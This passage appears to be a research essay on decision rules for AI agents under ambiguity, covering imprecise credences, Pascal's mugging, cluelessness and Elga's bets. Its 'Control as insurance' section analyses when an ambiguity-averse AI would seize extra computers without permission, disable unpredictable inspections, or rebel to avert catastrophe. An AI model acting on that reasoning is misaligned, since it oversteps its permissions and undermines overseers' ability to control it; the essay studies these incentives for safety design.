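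Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with a simpler distinction between expecting things to go badly and focusing on the cases where they do. Only the first directly supports the blackout. If a capable attacker has targeted the grid, 0.4 may be a realistic forecast. The cryptographer's reason supports building a grid that can withstand attacks but doesn't justify cutting the power today.

### Control as insurance

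Some drastic actions would give the agent more control. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and Forethought expects it may be very hard to train AIs not to seek them. Ambiguity aversion could give an agent another reason to seek resources, since spare resources would protect it if one of the worst world-models it finds plausible were true.

Suppose a task is worth 100 and the agent's chance of completing it is between 0.5 and 0.95. Taking over extra computers without permission would make the chance exactly 0.9 but subtract 10 from the payoff. The agent's lowest expected payoff is 50 without the computers and 80 with them, so a worst-case reasoner takes them. A Bayesian with a credence of 0.85 in completing the task without the computers expects 85 without them and 80 with them, so it does not take them.

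Ambiguity about oversight has the opposite effect. If the operators' chance of catching and stopping the agent could be as high as 0.6, taking the computers could be worth as little as 0.4 × 90 − 10 = 26, so the worst-case agent leaves them alone. A known 10% chance of being caught wouldn't deter it, because taking them would still be worth 71. Unpredictable inspections may therefore deter an ambiguity-averse agent more than frequent ones it understands well. But if the agent had an easy and reliable way to disable the inspections, its ambiguity aversion would give it a reason to disable them.

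Forethought examines a related worry, that a risk-averse AI might try to take over to prevent a catastrophe. In its example, an AI wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips. As in Forethought's main example, the chance of a successful rebellion is 50% and the chance of payment is 51%. A successful rebellion would prevent the catastrophe, while payment would be enough to make 394 blue paperclips.

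Rebellion leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe, while cooperation leaves a 20% chance. But payment in blue paperclips would partly offset a catastrophe, and cooperation leaves only a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe without that payment. Under the strongly risk-averse utility function that Forethought uses, a catastrophe with payment is about a fiftieth as bad as one without it, so the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate.

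This reassurance depends on the AI's confidence that it will be paid, and can use the payment, if a catastrophe occurs. According to Forethought, an AI that puts the chance at 50% will follow instructions that roughly double the risk of catastrophe. At 90% it tolerates a tenfold increase, and at 99.9% a thousandfold one. If the AI is also averse to ambiguity and finds anything from 50% to 99.9% plausible, it will act on the 50% figure and may refuse any instruction that more than doubles the risk.

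Forethought also considers whether an AI might seek control to make the distant future less variable. It calculates that slightly higher pay would easily outweigh this motive for a risk-averse AI. An ambiguity-averse AI might care more about it, because it may be unable to bound the long-run effects of cooperating. But it could be just as ignorant about what would follow a takeover, which would count against rebelling.

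The case for insurance-like power-seeking rests on examples like these. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* breaks the wider argument about dangerous AI into premises that critics can challenge separately. One is that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans, and another is that this will grow into the disempowerment of humanity. An insurance motive would support the first premise, but taking a few extra computers is far from disempowering humanity.

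The bandit experiments can't settle the question, because their agents had no resources to seize and no overseers to evade. Forethought's first language-model experiments tested attitudes to risk, not ambiguity. In a forum discussion of Forethought's proposal, a critic doubted that current techniques could make even risk aversion carry over to a superintelligent AI. One of the proposal's authors was also unsure, but thought it likely enough to be worth trying. A direct test of the insurance motive would offer an agent extra resources and vary whether it was unsure about its task or about its overseers.

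## Do imprecise credences stop an agent from chasing tiny probabilities of vast payoffs?

An agent that maximizes expected utility can let a tiny probability determine its choice if the payoff attached to it is large enough. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even 3^^^3, which is far smaller, is a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion threes. Such numbers take only a few symbols to write, so for an AI with a simplicity prior, a slightly longer description can multiply the payoff by far more than it divides the probability. Yudkowsky worried that, while people would dismiss the stranger, an AI has no common sense apart from its code with which to reject what the code recommends.

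*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal's utility is unbounded, meaning that however good a payoff is, a larger one can be worth much more to him. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet because it is worth only one happy day to him.

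The problem can arise without a mugger. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, point out that any stranger in a stadium might have the power to deliver a vast payoff and might reward a gift with it. If the expected payoff means Pascal should give the mugger his wallet, he should also offer it to one of these strangers.

### The offer under each decision rule

Suppose a mugger asks an agent for 5 units and promises 10³⁰ in return. If p is the agent's credence that paying brings the reward, the expected value of paying is 10³⁰ × p − 5 and the expected value of refusing is 0, so paying is better whenever p is above 5 × 10⁻³⁰.

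| Credence in the promise | Lowest value of paying | Highest value of paying | Worst-case rule | Maximality and E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10⁻²⁰ | about 10¹⁰ | about 10¹⁰ | Pay | Pay |
| 0 to 10⁻²⁰ | −5 | about 10¹⁰ | Refuse | Either |
| 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻²⁰ | 99,995 | about 10¹⁰ | Pay | Pay |

A worst-case agent whose credence ranges from 0 to 10⁻²⁰ keeps its money. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both paying and refusing, so an agent using either rule is safe only if it refuses by default. If the agent thinks the probability is at least 10⁻²⁵, none of the three rules protects it.

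Any lower bound below 5 × 10⁻³⁰ defeats this offer, even if it isn't zero. But the mugger can promise more. If the lower bound is 10⁻⁴⁰, a promise of 10⁵⁰ again makes paying worth at least 10¹⁰. The agent could respond by lowering the bound as the promises grow. Bostrom's Pascal does something similar early in the conversation, when he doubts that the mugger even has 20,000 livres. To work against every offer, though, the bound would have to shrink at least as fast as the promises grow, and a simplicity prior doesn't shrink that fast.

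Yudkowsky considered penalizing hypotheses that require a lot of computation. This would deal with the mugger, but he doubted that the penalty was correct. It would also favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies.

### Belief that cannot move from zero

Philosophers had already argued about a lower bound of zero when discussing Pascal's wager. In its standard form, believing in God brings an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has a finite value. Any positive probability of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so an expected-utility maximizer should try to believe in God however small that probability is.

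*Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager* (Hájek 2000) considers an agnostic whose credence in God ranges from zero to some higher number. Under the distribution that gives God zero probability, the value of belief is just the value of a believer's life in a world without God, which may be lower than that of a non-believer's life. If so, belief has the higher expected value under some of the agnostic's distributions but not under others, and rationality doesn't require it. Pascal's argument gives a strict atheist no reason to believe, and Hájek's point was that an agnostic's credal set can include the atheist's probability.

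Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal’s Wager?*, replied that this agnostic is a dogmatist. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If P(H) is zero, so is P(H | E). Duncan, who isn't a believer, says he would change his mind if a booming voice came from above and a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, appeared in the sky. Even then, the agnostic's lower bound would stay at zero. Duncan adds that the agnostic would refuse to pay a penny for a bet that pays $100 million if God exists.

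The mugger's offer has the same problem. Suppose the mugger performs feats that are 10²³ times more likely if the magic is real than if it isn't. A credence of 10⁻²⁰ rises to 99.9%, and one of 10⁻²⁵ rises to about 1%, but a credence of zero doesn't change. A range from 0 to 10⁻²⁰ therefore becomes a range from 0 to 99.9%, and an agent using the worst-case rule still won't pay 5 units for 10³⁰. Neiva adds in *Pascal’s Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities* that if such a range ever narrows to a single number, that number has to be zero.

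One response comes from Rinard (2018), who argues in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability* that no rational agent's range includes zero for a contingent claim, one that could be either true or false. She concludes that imprecise credences make no difference to whether the wager succeeds. They can still make a difference to the mugging, because its payoff is finite. Suppose the agent's range includes every number above zero up to 10⁻²⁰. An infinite reward makes paying infinitely valuable under every distribution in this set. With a reward of 10³⁰, however, some distributions put the probability so low that paying is still a loss, so the worst-case agent refuses. Evidence can't raise the lower bound of its range either. Each distribution responds to evidence, but however strong the evidence is, some distributions start too low for it to raise them far. The agent is therefore as stubborn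 as Duncan's agnostic, although none of its distributions is dogmatic.

Some philosophers defend credences of zero. Hájek and Jackson note that in standard probability theory, the chance that a radium atom decays at exactly noon is zero, though it might happen, so a credence of zero doesn't always express certainty. They also mention that many philosophers think God either necessarily exists or necessarily doesn't, which might justify including zero in the range for God. Neither point helps much with the mugger, who makes an ordinary contingent claim about what will happen tomorrow.

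A more practical solution is to let the agent drop distributions that predicted the evidence badly. The distribution with a credence of 10⁻²⁰ assigned the mugger's feats, before they happened, about 1,000 times the probability that the distribution with a credence of zero did. If the agent discards every distribution that did more than 100 times worse than the best one, it drops the distribution at zero and many others close to it, and the lower bound jumps to about 90%. The agent can now learn that the mugger is honest. But its designers have to decide how badly a distribution must do before the agent drops it, and setting that limit too low makes the agent easier to fool.

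Duncan also argues that a lower bound of zero protects only agents that consider only the worst case. Under α-maximin, the agent refuses the offer only if it gives the highest value less than about one two-billionth of the weight. Under Ellsberg's rule, an agent whose best guess of the payoff's probability is 10⁻²² pays unless it gives that guess less than about one twenty-millionth of the weight. These milder rules could prevent an unnecessary blackout in the power grid example, but they give almost no protection against the mugger. Minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest, also pays, since paying risks a regret of 5 and refusing risks one of about 10¹⁰.

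### When the offer is a threat

Yudkowsky's original mugger makes a threat. Suppose the agent must pay 5 units or risk losing 10³⁰, and its credence that refusing will cause the loss is between 0 and 10⁻²⁰. Paying has an expected value of −5 if it is sure to prevent the loss. Refusing has an expected value between −10¹⁰ and 0, so the worst-case agent pays. The worst case now depends on the upper bound of the credence, so the lower bound of zero no longer matters. Maximality and E-admissibility again permit either option.

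To refuse under the worst-case rule, the agent would need an upper bound of at most 5 × 10⁻³⁰. Duncan derives the same kind of limit for a version of the wager in which God punishes non-believers. If the punishment is finite, the worst-case rule permits non-belief only when

upper bound on the probability of God ≤ cost of false belief / cost of punishment

If the punishment is 1,000 times as bad as believing falsely, the rule permits non-belief only when the upper bound is at most one in a thousand. If the punishment is infinite, the rule permits non-belief only to someone who is certain that God doesn't exist. Neiva leaves hell out and reaches a less definite result. When the range includes zero, the worst-case rule's verdict depends on whether believers or non-believers live better in a godless world.

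Duncan also asks when the worst-case rule is reasonable. He uses three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the worst outcome of the chosen option is still satisfactory, and the rejected options have intolerable worst outcomes. The mugger's offer doesn't meet the third condition, because losing 5 units is hardly intolerable. The threat meets all three, so of these two cases, Rawls's conditions support the rule only in the one where following it means giving in to the mugger.

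The agent can refuse to pay the mugger if it thinks that paying might cause the loss too. For example, the mugger or some other being might punish people who give in.

| Upper bound on the chance of the loss if the agent refuses | Upper bound if it pays | Lowest value of refusing | Lowest value of paying | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0 | −10¹⁰ | −5 | Pay |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | −10¹⁰ | −10¹⁰ − 5 | Refuse |
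| 10⁻²⁰ | 9.99 × 10⁻²¹ | −10¹⁰ | −9.99 × 10⁹ − 5 | Pay |

With equal upper bounds, the agent refuses because paying costs 5 units and doesn't improve the worst case. The two bounds have to match to within 5 × 10⁻³⁰, or one part in two billion, and a bigger threat requires a closer match. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that the two dangers cancel out. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance, so a threat is some evidence about what will happen. Yudkowsky had similarly warned in the post that even the smallest imbalance between the dangers would determine what the AI does.

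Imprecise credences help somewhat here. A precise prior would almost never give two different dangers exactly the same probability, whereas an agent that can say only "at most 10⁻²⁰" about each has equal upper bounds for both. But the bounds are equal because they are coarse, and if the agent treats the mugger's words as evidence at all, they may separate by enough to make it pay.

Measuring outcomes from a baseline protects the agent better. Compared with refusing, paying is worth 10³⁰ × p − 5, where p is the chance that paying prevents the loss. This is the same formula as for the offer, and its lowest value is −5 when p can be zero. An agent that takes refusal as its baseline and applies the worst-case rule to the difference therefore rejects the threat as well. This still requires zero to be a possible value of p. If p is at least 10⁻²⁵, the agent pays in both cases.

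Commitment is another possible defence against threats. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post, suggests that an agent can solve Yudkowsky's version by committing in advance to ignore blackmail and accept only trades that benefit both sides. This does not solve Bostrom's version, because his mugger proposes such a trade. A commitment also works only against someone it might deter. It would not help if the vast loss would come from an accident in a physics laboratory and the 5 units would fund a safety check.

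### Known chances and realistic long shots

An agent using the worst-case rule turns down a vast promised payoff only when its probability is ambiguous. Suppose a bank that the agent trusts completely offers 10³⁰ units if a fair coin lands heads 66 times in a row. The chance is unambiguous, at about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰, so the agent values the bet at about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ and would pay 5 for it. If the agent were sure only that the bank had at least a 1% chance of paying, it would still value the bet at over 10⁸. For an agent with unbounded utility, ambiguity aversion therefore prevents only one kind of fanatical choice, in which the agent gives up something for a vast gain that might have no chance of happening.

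A lower bound of zero is harder to defend when the mugging is more realistic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The argument relies on plausible claims about the long-term future and on the tiny chance that an everyday action changes it. It may be reasonable to set the lower bound for magic at zero, but it is much harder to claim that a small act has no chance of affecting future generations.

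Kaczmarek's unpublished manuscript *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* compares two cases with the same expected value. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the man but accept the warlord's offer.

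Imprecise credences can explain the difference. Weather records and physics support a lower bound above zero for snow, while nothing comparable supports one for magic. If the agent also has some minimum confidence in the warlord's word, it can accept her offer and reject the man's under the worst-case rule. This is an advantage over ignoring every probability below some number. But it depends on someone setting the lower bounds sensibly, and an agent that uses zero whenever it lacks good data will turn down many worthwhile long shots.

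### Bounded utility and ignoring small probabilities

An agent with bounded utility doesn't need imprecise credences to resist the mugger. If no outcome can be worth more than 1,000 units, a probability of 10⁻²⁰ adds at most 10⁻¹⁷ to the value of paying. A limit on how bad outcomes can be protects against threats in the same way. Forethought's utility function has an upper limit but no lower limit, so it protects an AI from vast promises but leaves it exposed to vast threats if it also counts losses as negative wealth. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has rewards between 0 and 1, which is enough to protect it from both.

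The alternative is to treat small enough probabilities as zero. Hájek and Jackson discuss Nicholas Smith's version, which allows a rational agent to ignore outcomes whose probabilities are below some threshold in each decision. Unlike a lower bound of zero, this works for threats and for bets with known chances. But it treats snow in Los Angeles the same as magic when both are equally unlikely. Hájek and Jackson also report Kosonen's argument that an agent that ignores small probabilities will accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

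Kaczmarek proposes that agents ignore outlandish events rather than improbable ones. An event is outlandish if it happens only under models of the world that the agent scarcely believes. Snow in Los Angeles is improbable but not outlandish, because it can happen under models we have good reason to accept, whereas rescue by magic would force us to give those models up. Kaczmarek's first version ignored any event that was too far, on average, from the agent's models, but he found that it could lead an agent to treat an event as certain when it happened only in a model with a credence of 2%. His final version therefore also takes into account the agent's credence in each model.

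Cohen and Hutter's agent already works somewhat like this, because it considers rare events within the world-models it keeps. With β = 0.95, it would ignore a model in which magic is real but still consider the chance of snow. If strong evidence for magic arrived, the weight of that model would rise and the agent would start to consider it. At very high values of β, though, it might consider that model from the start.

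Every way of avoiding fanaticism has a drawback. Hájek and Jackson summarize a paradox by Beckstead and Thomas, who argue that we must accept fanaticism, be implausibly risk-averse, or have intransitive preferences (preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C).

A series of trades illustrates the conflict. Suppose an agent starts with one happy year for sure. Each trade cuts its current chance of winning by 1% of that chance and multiplies the prize by as much as we like. Each trade looks good, but after about 4,600 of them the chance of winning is 10⁻²⁰. An agent that favors every trade and has transitive preferences must prefer that final gamble to the sure year, so it is a fanatic. An agent with bounded utility stops once the prize has more than 99% of the highest possible utility, because no larger prize can then make up for a 1% cut in its chance. An agent that ignores small probabilities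 stops at its threshold. Both therefore reject a trade that barely changes the odds, however large the new prize is.

Imprecise credences don't avoid this paradox, since every chance in the series is known. With unbounded utility, the worst-case agent makes all the trades. Some philosophers accept this result. Hájek and Jackson cite Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism because rejecting it has worse consequences, and Russell, who finds plausible principles on both sides. Bounded utility may still be the better choice for an AI. The AI would give up enormous prizes at extreme stakes, but few people would want it to gamble on its own judgement there.

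### A threshold based on the agent's own reliability

*Bounding the Long Tail*, an unreviewed preprint by Razdan, proposes a threshold specifically for AI agents. A large enough promised reward can reverse an agent's reluctance to do something harmful, and whoever makes the promise never has to deliver. Razdan would have the agent estimate the probability that its own reasoning or perception has failed completely, for example because of faulty hardware or deception, and ignore any hypothesis less likely than that. With a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the agent would ignore a mugger whose claims had a probability of 10⁻²⁰, whether the mugger made an offer or a threat.

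Razdan argues that the threshold isn't arbitrary because no evidence can make such a hypothesis more likely than a malfunction, which would explain the same evidence. If that were right, the agent would be as immovable as Duncan's agnostic. But a malfunction could produce countless different observations, so it may make any particular one very unlikely. Suppose the mugger's magic has a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰ and would certainly produce a particular observation. A malfunction has a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰ but would produce that observation with a probability of only 10⁻¹⁵. Once the agent makes the observation, magic is 100,000 times as likely as a malfunction. An agent that updated before applying the threshold could therefore change its mind.

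AI agents also act on a scale that makes small probabilities matter. If a million copies of an agent each take 1,000 actions a day, and each action has a 10⁻¹¹ chance of causing a disaster, every copy will ignore the danger, yet together they will cause a disaster every 100 days on average. Razdan answers a similar objection by saying that separate safety analyses, with their own thresholds, should deal with grave but very unlikely risks. He also suggests that a committee of independent agents could safely consider smaller probabilities than a single agent, because they are unlikely to fail together. Copies of one model wouldn't count as independent, since they may share the same flaw. Razdan reports no experiments and leaves it to future work to simulate how agents with different thresholds respond to deceptive offers.

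## Does an agent with a wide credal set freeze or choose arbitrarily?

Maximality and E-admissibility permitted both paying the mugger and refusing, so the agent's default decided whether it paid. The same can happen in ordinary decisions. Suppose an action is worth 10 units under one of an agent's priors and −10 under another, while doing nothing is worth 0 under both. The priors disagree about which option is better, so the agent can't rank one above the other.

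The agent also can't call the two options equally good, because then adding 1 unit to the action would make it better than doing nothing. The improved action is worth 11 or −9, so the agent still can't rank it against doing nothing, even though it is clearly better than the original action. The two options are incomparable, and insensitivity to small improvements is the typical sign of this. Maximality requires the action only once the improvement exceeds 10 units.

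Evidence can fail to settle the choice for the same reason. If a month of research raises the action's value by 1 unit under both priors, the agent is no closer to a decision. It may answer every question it can and still be unable to choose, because the priors disagree about the questions it can't answer.

Adding an option can change what the agent may do. If its only options are the original action and doing nothing, it may choose either. If the improved action is also available, it may no longer choose the original, but it may still do nothing. Mogensen (2019) notes this feature of maximality in *Maximal cluelessness* and warns that a verdict on two charities may not hold once a third is considered.

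The worst-case rule does rank these options, and it selects doing nothing because its worst case of 0 is higher than −10 or −9. With a wide credal set, a worst-case agent tends to freeze, while an agent that uses maximality may choose almost any option.

### Why distant consequences widen the credal set

Credal sets are likely to be widest for an agent that cares about all the consequences of its actions, however remote. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes two versions of the problem such an agent faces. She calls one of them simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. For example, helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive and everything those children later do. One of those children might become a murderous dictator, but for every story in which helping produces a dictator, there is an equally plausible one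 in which not helping does. The actual effects probably won't cancel out, since the sum of many random steps tends to drift away from zero. But if the agent gives the two stories equal credence, their expected effects cancel, and it can decide by the effects it foresees.

The philosopher James Lenman objects that this reasoning needs a principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal credence to possibilities when they have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle gives contradictory credences if people may divide up the possibilities however they like. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, because medical statistics relies on one.

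In complex cluelessness, the agent has some reasons to expect one option's remote effects to be systematically better, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetric, so the agent can't assume they cancel out.

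Mogensen applies this to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a young child's life for about $4,500 by one estimate, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. Studies conflict on whether preventing child deaths raises or lowers the population in the long run. A larger population may invent more and damage the environment more, and either could affect the risk of human extinction. One estimate he cites implies that extinction would prevent at least 10¹⁶ future lives. On that figure, raising the risk of extinction by more than one part in 10¹⁶ outweighs saving one life. If even one probability distribution in an altruist's credal set implies that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation raises the risk by that much more than giving to Make-A-Wish, maximality permits giving to Make-A-Wish. Mogensen concedes that he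 can't prove a rational credal set must be this wide, and relies largely on intuition.

Greaves also considers a stricter rule that forbids an option if any alternative is better under any distribution in the set. When no option is best under every distribution, this rule forbids every option, including doing nothing.

The problem is much smaller for an agent with a limited goal. No plausible probability distribution makes wandering blindly along a road safer than using the pavement. Designers could avoid most incomparability by having an agent consider only its task and the next few weeks, but the agent would then ignore any harm that comes later.

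### Is the imprecision real?

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, instead interprets a clueless agent as having a best-guess credence that further inquiry could change a lot. This fragility is a good reason to investigate before acting, but if investigation is too slow or expensive, the agent can still act on its best guess. Greaves allows that a reply like this, in which everyone simply settles on a precise credence, may be correct.

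Defenders of imprecise credences answer that a best guess given under pressure needn't be what the agent believes. The agent's evidence might narrow a probability to between 45% and 65% but give no reason to prefer 55% to 50%. Critics object that 45% and 65% are arbitrary too. Defenders reply that the ends of the range are vague, and that an agent still claims less by giving a rough range than by giving an exact number.

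*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a forum post, uses this vagueness against two of those defenders, Clifton and DiGiovanni. If no sharp line separates plausible distributions from implausible ones, the choice of which extreme distributions to include in the credal set is partly arbitrary, yet maximality lets any one of them prevent a verdict. For example, the agent that installs software updates breaks even when the chance of a fault is 25%. Maximality requires it to install if its range for that chance is 5% to 24%, but also permits waiting if the range is 5% to 26%. Whoever programs the agent still has to choose an exact upper end, even if the boundary of what is plausible is vague.

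Critics also argue that skilled forecasters who give exact percentages for geopolitical events do better than chance, so their precise numbers must carry information that a wide range would lose. This is a good argument against very wide ranges in familiar domains where forecasters can check their results. It has little bearing on Mogensen's case, which depends on differences of one part in 10¹⁶ in outcomes that nobody has scored.

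### Four ways to break a tie

An agent that can't rank its options still has to take one of them, and doing nothing is one of the options. The simplest solution is a fixed default. In the 1980s, the economist Truman Bewley suggested that people with incomplete preferences keep to the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution they consider, which he called inertia. An agent built this way is predictable, and its designers can inspect the default beforehand. But it forgoes gains that don't hold under every distribution, and two agents with the same beliefs and goals will act differently if they started from different positions. The choice of default is itself arbitrary, and other people may try to manipulate it.

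An agent that chooses at random needs no default and doesn't have to invent a reason for its choice, but it will sometimes take each drastic action its rule permits. With 20 alarms a year, a power-grid agent that tosses a coin between a blackout and leaving the power on would cause about ten blackouts. The odds also depend on how someone counts the options. If there are three ways to install an update and one way to wait, an agent that picks evenly among them installs 75% of the time. A series of random choices can also leave the agent worse off than when it started. It might swap the improved action for doing nothing, and later swap doing nothing for the original action, which is 1 unit worse than the improved one under both priors.

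The agent could instead use a second, precise prior whenever the credal set doesn't settle the choice. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, discusses one version, the midpoint rule, in which an agent whose credence runs from 10% to 80% bets as if it were 45%. Such an agent would pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens. Elga objects that if the evidence is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is too thin to justify a price of exactly $45. The midpoint also depends on the scale used. On the log-odds scale, which is just as natural, the midpoint between 10% and 80% is 40%.

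The objection is stronger if the second prior belongs to the credal set. An option that is best under one member of the set can't be worse than another option under every member, so maximality always permits it. Apart from exact ties, the agent therefore chooses like a Bayesian with that prior. The credal set no longer affects its choices, but it can still show when a choice rests on weakly supported numbers.

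The agent could use that signal to decide when to ask a human, as Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor. Asking works well when the person knows something the agent doesn't, such as how much the company would mind an interruption in service. If the person is equally clueless, they also have to choose arbitrarily, though they can be held responsible for the choice. Asking also takes time. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day and can't rank its options in 5% of them would ask 50 questions a day, and if it considered the distant future, it might have to ask about all 1,000.

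Defenders of imprecision suggest that when long-run effects don't determine which option is better, an altruist can decide on other moral grounds, such as a duty to stop a present atrocity. An AI agent could similarly follow its instructions or the law. This is less arbitrary than a coin toss, because the agent acts for a reason. But it lets a minor consideration decide the matter when the unresolved long-run effects may be far more important.

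### Elga's two bets

Elga uses a pair of bets to argue that perfectly rational agents never have imprecise credences. Suppose an agent's credence in some proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, ranges from 10% to 80%. With Bet A, the agent loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false, while Bet B pays $15 if H is true and loses the agent $10 if H is false. The agent knows that it will be offered one bet right after the other, that its credence in H won't change in between, and that it cares only about money.

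| Choice | Result if H is true | Result if H is false | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −10 | 15 | 12.5 | −5 |
| Bet B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each bet, considered separately, is good under some of the agent's distributions and bad under others, so maximality permits the agent to refuse it. An agent that refuses both bets turns down a certain gain of $5, and Bewley's inertia makes the agent refuse both. An agent with a precise credence never refuses both, because A is worth taking at any credence below 60% and B at any credence above 40%.

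Elga originally included the worst-case rule among those that can lead an agent to refuse both bets. The first item in Elga (2012), *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, corrects that passage. Mogensen, citing Sahlin and Weirich, explains that a worst-case agent accepts both bets if it reasons backwards from the second offer. If it has already taken A, it will accept B, because adding B turns a possible loss into a sure $5. If it has refused A, it will refuse B too, because B alone could be worth −$7.50. The agent therefore takes A, since doing so leads to $5 and refusing leads to nothing.

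This depends on the agent knowing about B in advance. If B comes as a surprise, the agent refuses A because A's lower expectation is −$5, and then refuses B. An agent that compares each choice with refusing does no better, even if it knows about B in advance. When offered B, it considers only what B would add, which could be −$7.50 in expectation, so it can't count on accepting B after accepting A.

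A natural reply is that agents should choose whole plans. "Refuse both" is worth less than "accept both" under every distribution, so maximality rules it out as a plan. The other three plans remain permissible. An agent that refuses A is then committed to taking B.

Elga rejects this with the example of Sally, who has been offered B. In one version, she has already refused A, and in the other, nobody offered it to her. Her beliefs and the monetary consequences of accepting B are the same in both versions, and she cares only about money. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B in the first version while letting her refuse it in the second. He also considers agents whose credences narrow to fit what they have just done, so that refusing A would raise the bottom of the range to 60%. He objects that a person would then become more confident of rain merely by choosing to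 wear a raincoat.

Some theorists think that a rational agent should keep to a good plan even when it no longer has a separate reason to. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also finds Elga's case unproven. The dispute matters less to designers of an AI agent, because they can build it to keep its plans whether or not philosophers agree that Sally should. One way to do this is with the infra-Bayesian update, which stores the value of branches that the evidence has ruled out.

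Planning has limits, however. A plan can't cover an offer that the agent didn't foresee, and the number of plans grows quickly. Thirty yes-or-no decisions allow more than a billion combinations. Comparing plans also rules out only those that are worse than another plan under every distribution, so most of the original ties remain. A strategy for a whole career in charity is no easier to rank than a single donation if both depend on the same unknown effects.

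A forum post that shares Elga's title, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, uses his argument to dismiss the claim that impartial altruists have no reason to prefer any action to any other. But his two bets count only against agents that judge each decision in isolation. An agent that chooses between plans can avoid the sure loss and still be clueless about the distant future.

### When learning makes a credence wider

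Evidence normally helps an agent decide, but it can also turn a precise credence into a wide one, which is called dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result, so the agent's credence in heads is exactly 50%. Let X be an unrelated proposition whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone offers to tell the agent whether the coin and X match, meaning that either the coin landed heads and X is true, or it landed tails and X is false.

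If X has probability x, the chance of heads together with a match is x/2. The chance of a match is x/2 + (1 − x)/2, which is always 1/2. Therefore

P(heads | match) = x and P(heads | no match) = 1 − x

Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, the agent's credence in heads widens from 50% to that whole range, whichever answer it receives.

Now suppose the agent can pay 40 for a bet that returns 100 on heads. Before it hears an answer, the bet has an expected profit of 10, so a worst-case agent accepts. After either answer, the bet's lower expectation is −40, so the agent refuses. The agent can predict that hearing the answer will make it refuse the bet and forgo the expected profit of 10, so it would pay up to 10 not to hear it.

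A Bayesian with a precise prior never does this. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower the expected value of such an agent's decision. Evidence is free in this sense if it leaves the available options and the value of their outcomes unchanged, so the name of the murderer in an unread detective novel doesn't count. If the evidence could be any of E₁, E₂ and so on, and the agent can choose any action A, Good's result is that

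Σ P(Eₖ) × max over A of EU(A | Eₖ) ≥ max over A of Σ P(Eₖ) × EU(A | Eₖ)

where EU is expected utility. The left side is the value of choosing after the evidence arrives, and the right side is the value of choosing without it. An agent that has the evidence can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. A Bayesian who thinks X is 90% likely would bet after a match and refuse otherwise, for an expected profit of 25 instead of 10.

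Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain the difference by imagining the credal set as a committee. One member is sure that X is true and another is sure that it is false. Each would like to learn whether the coin matches if he or she alone could then decide about the bet. But they know that the committee will decide, and that under the worst-case rule one pessimist is enough to make it refuse, so they all agree to stay ignorant.

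Under maximality, the committee might do either after it hears the answer. The member who is sure of X values a bet after a match at 60 and a bet after a mismatch at −40. Hearing the answer could therefore be worth anything from −20 to 30 to this member, depending on which bets the committee makes. Staying ignorant is worth 10, or slightly less if the agent has to pay for it. Neither hearing the answer nor staying ignorant is clearly better, so maximality permits both. Bradley and Steele prove that, in general, maximality sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it. They report the same result for E-admissibility.

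They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences can do better, because rules that rank every pair of options, as the worst-case rule does, will sometimes require the agent to avoid evidence. They therefore give up the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is always irrational, and propose instead that avoiding it should never be an agent's only permissible choice.

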